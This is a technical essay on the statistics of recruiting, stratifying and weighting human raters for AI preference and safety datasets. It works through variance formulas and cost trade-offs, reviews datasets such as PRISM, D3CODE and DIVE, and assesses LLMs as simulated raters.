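Suppose the company with the festival joke decides that everyone affected should count, and hires raters in both regions. The data now includes the missing opinion. When the company hired in only one region, its result also depended on which region it picked. Hiring in both removes that choice, so the regions become strata rather than clusters, and the difference between them no longer contributes to the sampling error.

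### The variance of a stratified estimate

Let stratum h hold a share W_h of the target population, let S_h² be the variance of opinion inside it, and suppose the company hires n_h raters there at random. It averages the answers within each stratum, then combines those averages in proportion to W_h:

Var(mean) = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

Differences between strata don't appear in this formula. In the joke case, 10% of people object in the first region and 80% in the second, so the variances within the regions are 0.09 and 0.16. The second region has 40% of the people affected. With 600 raters from the first region and 400 from the second, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample of 1,000 people. A simple random sample would need about 2,000 people to match the stratified sample's standard error.

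Survey statisticians call this 600/400 split proportional allocation, because it matches the population. Its design effect is about 1 − ρ, so the similarity within groups that reduces the effective sample size of a clustered pool increases that of a stratified one. The joke is an extreme case, with a ρ of 0.5. At a ρ of 0.05, stratification would raise the effective sample size of 1,000 raters to only about 1,050, and nearly all of its benefit would come from avoiding the clustering loss.

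Neyman allocation minimizes the variance for a fixed number of raters by setting n_h in proportion to W_h × S_h, which assigns more raters to strata where people disagree more. Here the company would hire 529 raters from one stratum and 471 from the other, and the standard error would fall by about 1%. The gain is usually small for yes-or-no questions, since S_h only varies between 0.3 and 0.5 when approval is between 10% and 90%. The company would also have to know S_h before collecting the data, so proportional allocation is normally good enough for an overall average.

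A proportional sample of 1,000 raters includes only 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population, which is too few to report that group's opinions separately. The 95% margin of error for the group can be as large as 22 points, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 96 raters. A company could hire 96 raters from the small group and 904 from everyone else, then weight the small group back down to 2% in the overall average. If opinion varies equally in both groups, this reduces the effective sample size for the overall average by only about 6%.

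### What full coverage demands

In the scenario with 1,000 raters in five pools, 100,000 labels were worth about 304 independent ones. If those five pools make up the whole target population, and each has its proper share of the raters, the pool term disappears:

Var(mean) = 0.285/1,000 + 0.7/100,000 = 0.000292

The labels are then worth about 3,400, and the smallest detectable margin between two models falls from 9 points to 2.8.

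To benefit from stratification, a company has to recruit from every group in the target population, know how large each group is, and choose people within each group more or less at random. Renaming its existing clusters as strata isn't enough. Leaving out a group biases the estimate. If 10% of users belong to a missing group whose approval rate is 30 points lower than everyone else's, the estimate will be 3 points too high however many labels the company buys.

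Few companies could hire in every country where people use their chatbot. In similar situations, survey statisticians often include all the largest units and sample the rest. Suppose countries are the pools, five large countries have 60% of the users, and many small ones share the other 40% equally. If the company hires in all five large countries and in five small ones drawn at random, only the small ones contribute a pool term to the variance, which is 0.4² × 0.015/5 = 0.00048. The 100,000 labels would then have an effective sample size of about 1,300, compared with about 560 if they came from ten equal pools drawn at random.

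### How many raters to hire from each pool

Where full coverage is out of reach, the company has to choose between more pools and larger pools. Let a new pool cost c_pool before anyone in it does any work, and let each rater cost c_rater. A pool of m raters then costs c_pool + m × c_rater. With K pools, the variance is proportional to [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]/K. Holding the budget fixed and minimizing the variance gives:

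m = √[(c_pool / c_rater) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a pool costs 100 times as much as a rater and ρ is 0.05, the best pool size is about 44 raters. The next table assumes $10,000 per pool for contracts, training and quality checks, and $100 per rater. It also assumes that each rater gives enough labels for the company to know their tastes well, as did the calculation that gave 1,000 raters an effective sample size of 91.

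| Raters per pool | Pools | Raters in total | Cost | Effective raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | $150,000 | 91 |
| 100 | 7 | 700 | $140,000 | 118 |
| 44 | 10 | 440 | $144,000 | 140 |
| 20 | 12 | 240 | $144,000 | 123 |

The company does better with 440 raters than with 1,000, and spends slightly less. The pool size doesn't have to match the rule closely, since pools of 20 or 100 still do better than pools of 200. The best size depends on ρ, which nobody has measured for vendors. It would be about 100 raters per pool if ρ were 0.01, and 20 if ρ were 0.2. A company that knows nothing about ρ could reasonably start with pools of about 50 and adjust after an interpenetrated test.

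### More items or more raters per item

The company also has to decide how many raters should judge each item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for test data in *Forest vs Tree*, with a fixed budget of N items times K raters per item. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels, including D3, the offensive-comments dataset. The simulator generated answers for two models, one that matched the human label distribution exactly and one that matched it with noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest budget at which they could reliably tell the two apart.

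The best number of raters per comment depended mostly on how the models were scored. In the D3 simulation, comparing each model's most common label with the humans' required 2,500 labels, with two raters per comment. Comparing the whole distribution of labels required only 1,000, with 140 raters per comment. So a company that only wants the majority label should buy more items, while one that cares about the size of a minority should probably buy more raters for each item.

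I would not take the figure of 140 raters per comment literally, because 1,000 labels would then cover only about seven comments. The simulator draws every comment from the same distribution, so it does not penalize a test set that misses whole topics. The best number of raters also depended on the statistical criterion. For the same comparison of distributions and the same 1,000 labels, seven raters per comment gave the narrowest confidence interval. Pandita and colleagues have not checked the simulator's predictions against newly collected data.

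The simulation also leaves out clustering. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, acknowledge that their simulator treats responses to different items as independent, although real raters judge many items and carry their biases from one to the next. In related simulations they report, at least 25 raters were needed on each of 1,000 items under one measure of error. Such targets would be harder to reach with raters from a single pool. If ρ is 0.05 for a given item, 140 raters from one pool are equivalent to about 18 independent raters, compared with about 72 if they are split evenly across seven pools.

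Most datasets fall far short of these numbers. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, give about three labels per item as typical for large projects. They point out that no item can have a representative set of raters unless the entire sample judges it. With three labels per item, a company can't get one from each of five countries. It can rotate the countries so that raters from each one judge a random share of the items on every topic, which balances the dataset as a whole but not the individual items.

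### Recruitment in practice

Several research projects have tried to recruit more broadly than the companies did in 2022.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt at stratified recruitment for preference data. Through Prolific, the team recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In Britain and the United States, the team used samples of at least 300 people each, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, it ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of raters, because Prolific's workers outside those two countries are mostly in Europe and North America.

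PRISM's two national samples were still somewhat skewed, and the dataset as a whole leans towards White, Western and educated people. All participants also had to speak English. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset on values, describes PRISM as leaning extremely towards Western countries. This skew matters less for a study of American preferences than for one presented as representing the world.

Kirk and colleagues used their data to test whether the choice of raters changes who benefits. They drew groups at random from the national samples, let each group pick the chatbot it rated highest, and measured how much other people liked that choice. Groups of 100 chose better than groups of 10. In the American sample, all-male groups chose worse for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 White people chose better for the average American than representative groups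 did, so a company that looked only at the average would have seen no reason to recruit anyone else, even though these groups' choices left non-White people worse off.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers fewer countries than PRISM but balances regions more evenly. The researchers divided the world into eight regions and recruited at least 500 people in each, from two to four countries per region. Within each region, men, women and people aged 18 to 30 could each make up at most 60% of the raters, and at least 15% had to be 50 or over. At least three raters from every region judged each comment.

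The age quota failed in two regions. Only 53 of the 530 raters (10%) in sub-Saharan Africa and 71 of the 549 (13%) in Latin America were 50 or older. South Korea and Qatar fell short of the planned 100 raters per country. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) explains that Eastern Europe is missing because Russia's war in Ukraine halted recruitment there. Davani and colleagues chose countries partly by where their recruitment panel could find people, and all raters had to be fluent in English. Someone in Egypt or Brazil who can judge insults in English is probably not typical of either country.

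Filling a quota also doesn't guarantee that groups have equal influence. D3's raters could answer that they did not understand a comment, and the analysis dropped those answers. The loss was small, but women chose this option more often than men (5% of the time versus 3%), and people over 50, the hardest age group to recruit, chose it slightly more often than younger people.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) recruited 23 to 25 people in each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity to rate DIVE, the set of 1,000 AI-generated images. They split the images among the people in each combination, about 50 per person, so that most images got roughly one rating from every combination. This balances the raters for each image, but one person's rating can't show what a group such as young Latina women thinks of that image.

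Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how many images an evaluation would fail to flag if it left out a stratum of raters. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotypes, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 images, or about 6%, that the other raters would have passed. An evaluation without South Asian raters would probably have missed the images that group flagged, and adding more raters from the other groups would not have fixed this.

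Recruiting groups of equal size is efficient for comparing the groups but not for estimating a national average. Suppose White people make up 70% of a population and the other four ethnic groups 7.5% each. If DIVE's 637 raters were split evenly among the five groups, weighting them to match that population would leave an effective sample size of about 249.

The Community Alignment dataset is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons from the five countries that Zhang and colleagues studied. Within each country they built a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Those subsets contain 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators, so the full dataset also includes nearly 1,400 annotators outside the balanced design. The subsets aren't balanced on education or region within a country, unlike the project's separate survey, run by the polling company YouGov.

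That project also found a problem that no recruitment plan can fix. Raters can express a preference only if the answers differ on it. When Zhang and colleagues had language models write four answers to an everyday prompt, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer that favored traditional values, or none that favored economic and physical security over self-expression. A religious rater and a secular one may then choose the same answer because none of the four is religious.

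The Community Alignment study tested whether similar answers hide differences in raters' preferences by retraining models on PRISM's prompts, using an AI judge that always preferred one kind of value. With PRISM's original answers, the trained models' win rates stayed close to chance. When one model wrote four deliberately different answers to each prompt, win rates rose to around 70–90%. The study therefore showed its raters deliberately varied answers. A low intra-cluster correlation (ρ) in an older dataset could partly reflect answers that were too similar for raters to disagree about.

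In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic recruited members of the public to write rules instead of labels, turned their statements into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. Sana and colleagues later judged their own models by the resulting 75 principles. Collecting rules avoids the shortage of raters per item, since everyone who votes on a principle influences every answer it applies to.

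*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's constitution performed as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own, or better. The paper also warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. A group with 2% of the population can have 2% of the seats and still lose every vote. The participants were also all American, so for a chatbot with users worldwide they form a single national cluster.

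None of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed was stratified by culture, age, gender and ethnicity together. D3 came closest, with age and gender quotas inside each region, and it was the only one in which the effect of demographics clearly differed between cultures. This may be because the other datasets weren't built to detect such a difference. A full design would be expensive. Crossing DIVE's 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity with four cultural quadrants makes 120 cells, which would require 2,880 people at 24 raters per cell. The designers would also have to decide what categories such as "Black" or "Latinx" should mean in a country like Indonesia.

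### Weighting the raters a company already has

A company that already has its labels may not want to recruit again, but it can give some raters more weight than others. Survey researchers do this routinely. One method, raking, adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the population on age, then gender, then education, and repeats until all three match at once. It needs only the population totals for each trait, so the company doesn't have to find raters for all 120 combinations of traits. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter say that machine-learning researchers typically make no such correction.

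PAIR, the method that Eckman and colleagues tested in their simulation, brings this idea to training data. Each rater in stratum s gets the weight:

w_s = P_s / S_s

P_s is the stratum's share of the population and S_s is its share of the raters. PAIR then scales and rounds the weights and copies each label that many times, so ordinary training code can use the result.

The simulated population was half tolerant and half sensitive. For each of 3,000 tweets, one dataset had six labels from each type. Another had six from the tolerant type and three from the sensitive type, which gives tolerant labels a weight of 0.75 and sensitive labels a weight of 1.5. Only the ratio between weights matters, so PAIR kept the tolerant labels unchanged and copied each sensitive label once. Eckman and colleagues trained the same language classifier on each version.

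With unbalanced raters, the model's calibration error grew with the distance between the two types of rater. After the copying, the error stayed close to that from balanced data, even when the types were far apart. A company that looked only at the F1 score, which measures how well a model gets yes-or-no answers right, would not have seen the calibration error grow or the copying reduce it.

Results were less clear for hate speech, which was much rarer. Copying brought no overall gain there, although it seemed to help on tweets that divided the raters about evenly. The test conditions also favored weighting, because there were only two types of people, the researchers knew everyone's type, and raters differed only by type. With real raters, weighting by age removes bias only if age is related to the labels.

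Copying a label adds no information, and Kish has a formula for the price. Unequal weights multiply the variance by roughly:

n Σw² / (Σw)²

In PAIR's adjusted data, six labels for each tweet have a weight of 1 and three have a weight of 2. The factor is 9 × 18/144 = 1.125, so the twelve labels that the model sees for each tweet have an effective sample size of eight. The loss from nine labels to eight is small because the imbalance is modest.

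The precision lost to weighting grows quickly with the imbalance in the sample. If 90% of 1,000 raters come from one half of the population and 10% from the other, correcting the split to 50/50 requires weights of 0.56 and 5, respectively. These weights inflate the variance by a factor of 2.78, which leaves 360 effective raters.

Weighting can still reduce the total error. In the earlier example with this 90/10 split, the unweighted estimate was 12 points too high. The weighted estimate has no bias if the raters are typical of their halves, and its standard error is 2.6 points. With 1,000 raters and opinion close to evenly divided, weighting makes the estimate worse when the two halves differ by less than about 5 points, because the noise it adds then outweighs the bias it removes.

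Clustering reduces the effective sample size further. Suppose the 100 underrepresented raters all work for one vendor, the other 900 work for five other vendors, and ρ is 0.05. The 100 raters then provide about as much information as 17 independent raters, but weighting makes them count for half of the estimate. The effective sample size is about 57, compared with 360 if the raters were not clustered. So before a company weights up a small group, it should check how many pools the group comes from.

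There is little evidence yet on how weighting raters affects chatbots. In the experiment by Sana and colleagues, the model with weighted raters beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time, possibly because American demographics had little effect on those preferences.

Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the sample. If the group's sample share S_s is zero, its weight P_s/S_s is undefined, and there are no labels to weight. A nearly missing group is almost as bad. Weighting 10 of 1,000 raters to represent half the population would reduce the effective sample size to about 40.

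Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter also list multilevel regression with poststratification, which can produce an estimate even for a cell with no raters. The method estimates how opinion varies with traits such as age and country, predicts the opinion of people with each combination of traits, and averages the predictions, weighted by population share. If the data included no older women from Kenya, it would estimate their opinions from those of younger Kenyan women and older women elsewhere. This assumes that age has much the same effect everywhere, and the results from D3 suggest that it may not.

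### What a balanced sample can still miss

Quotas and weights both assume that the raters in a stratum resemble the people they represent. This may not hold, because raters choose to do this work. In a Pew Research Center comparison that Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter present, even the most accurate online sample was off by an average of 5.8 points across 20 questions with known answers.

Stratification does not remove an error that every stratum shares. If raters in all countries are 5 points more likely than their neighbors to favor a thorough answer, a perfectly balanced dataset will also be 5 points off. Its labels can then be worth at most 0.25/0.05², or 100 independent people, even if stratification raises the effective sample size calculated from the variance formula from 304 to 3,400.

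Strata can also share a vendor. PRISM and DIVE recruited all their raters through Prolific, and Community Alignment recruited all its annotators through one labeling platform. Suppose the 1.5% of variance between pools in the 100,000-label scenario consists of 0.5% between countries and 1% between vendors. Suppose also that five countries make up the whole population and that each has 200 raters.

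| Recruitment in the five countries | Effective labels |
|---|---|
| One vendor for all five countries | 97 |
| A different vendor in each country | 436 |
| Ten vendors in each country | about 2,000 |

All three rows stratify by country, but the first result is still worse than the original 304. These shares are invented, and a vendor's influence may well differ between its offices, which would make the first result less severe. Still, a global vendor with one training manual could plausibly lose most of the benefit of hiring globally.

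Country is a rough substitute for culture. In the YouGov survey, all five countries had a substantial share of people in each quadrant of the cultural map, so a quota of 200 Indians doesn't control which Indians are recruited. Davani and colleagues recorded neither caste nor sexual orientation, because they kept to categories that people recognize everywhere and avoided the most sensitive questions. Saakyan and colleagues suggest finer regional data as an alternative.

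Better strata require more personal information. A record that gives someone's country, age, ethnicity and religion may identify them even without a name, and Saakyan and colleagues warn that the risk grows with each added trait. Davani and colleagues set quotas only for men and women because asking about non-binary gender is unsafe in many countries. Fleisig and colleagues add that repeated requests can burden small minorities who get little in return. A company that employs its raters may also not be free to use quotas, as OpenAI found with its InstructGPT contractors.

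### AI models as substitute raters

If some strata are hard to recruit, a company might use a language model to simulate their members' ratings. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by telling a small version of Google's Gemma to rate the DIVE images as, for example, an Asian woman of Generation X. The rank correlation with real raters from the same group averaged 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. Without a description of the rater, it was only 0.02. Adding examples of real ratings did not improve the result.

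Saakyan and colleagues set an easier task, predicting whether most people in a cultural quadrant would call an item unsafe. They trained two small models on human ratings and prompted two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On two of the three datasets, all four models beat a rule that always answers "unsafe", but they did not consistently beat it on D3, the only dataset with all four quadrants.

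Both studies used small models, and much stronger ones exist now, so these scores are not an upper limit. But a thousand simulated raters from one model, even a better one, would still be a single cluster, probably with a high ρ, as in the repeated verdicts that Zhang and Martinez studied. Giving each simulated rater different instructions would add variety, but all of it would depend on how that one model represents the views of the people it simulates. The results would also be hard to check. As Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter point out, nobody can validate synthetic answers without real ones, and real answers are scarcest in the missing strata.

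A more promising use of a model is to decide which comments are worth paying raters from every stratum to label. Saakyan and colleagues trained Gemma to separate comments that only one quadrant found offensive from comments that nobody did. Its F1 score was 0.72, a small improvement on the roughly 0.67 that flagging every comment would give. Half the comments in the test set were ones that only one quadrant found offensive, whereas the share in D3 is closer to a tenth. With a better classifier, a company could send flagged comments to raters in every stratum and the rest to whichever raters are available. It could also send a random sample of the unflagged comments to every stratum to check what the classifier misses.
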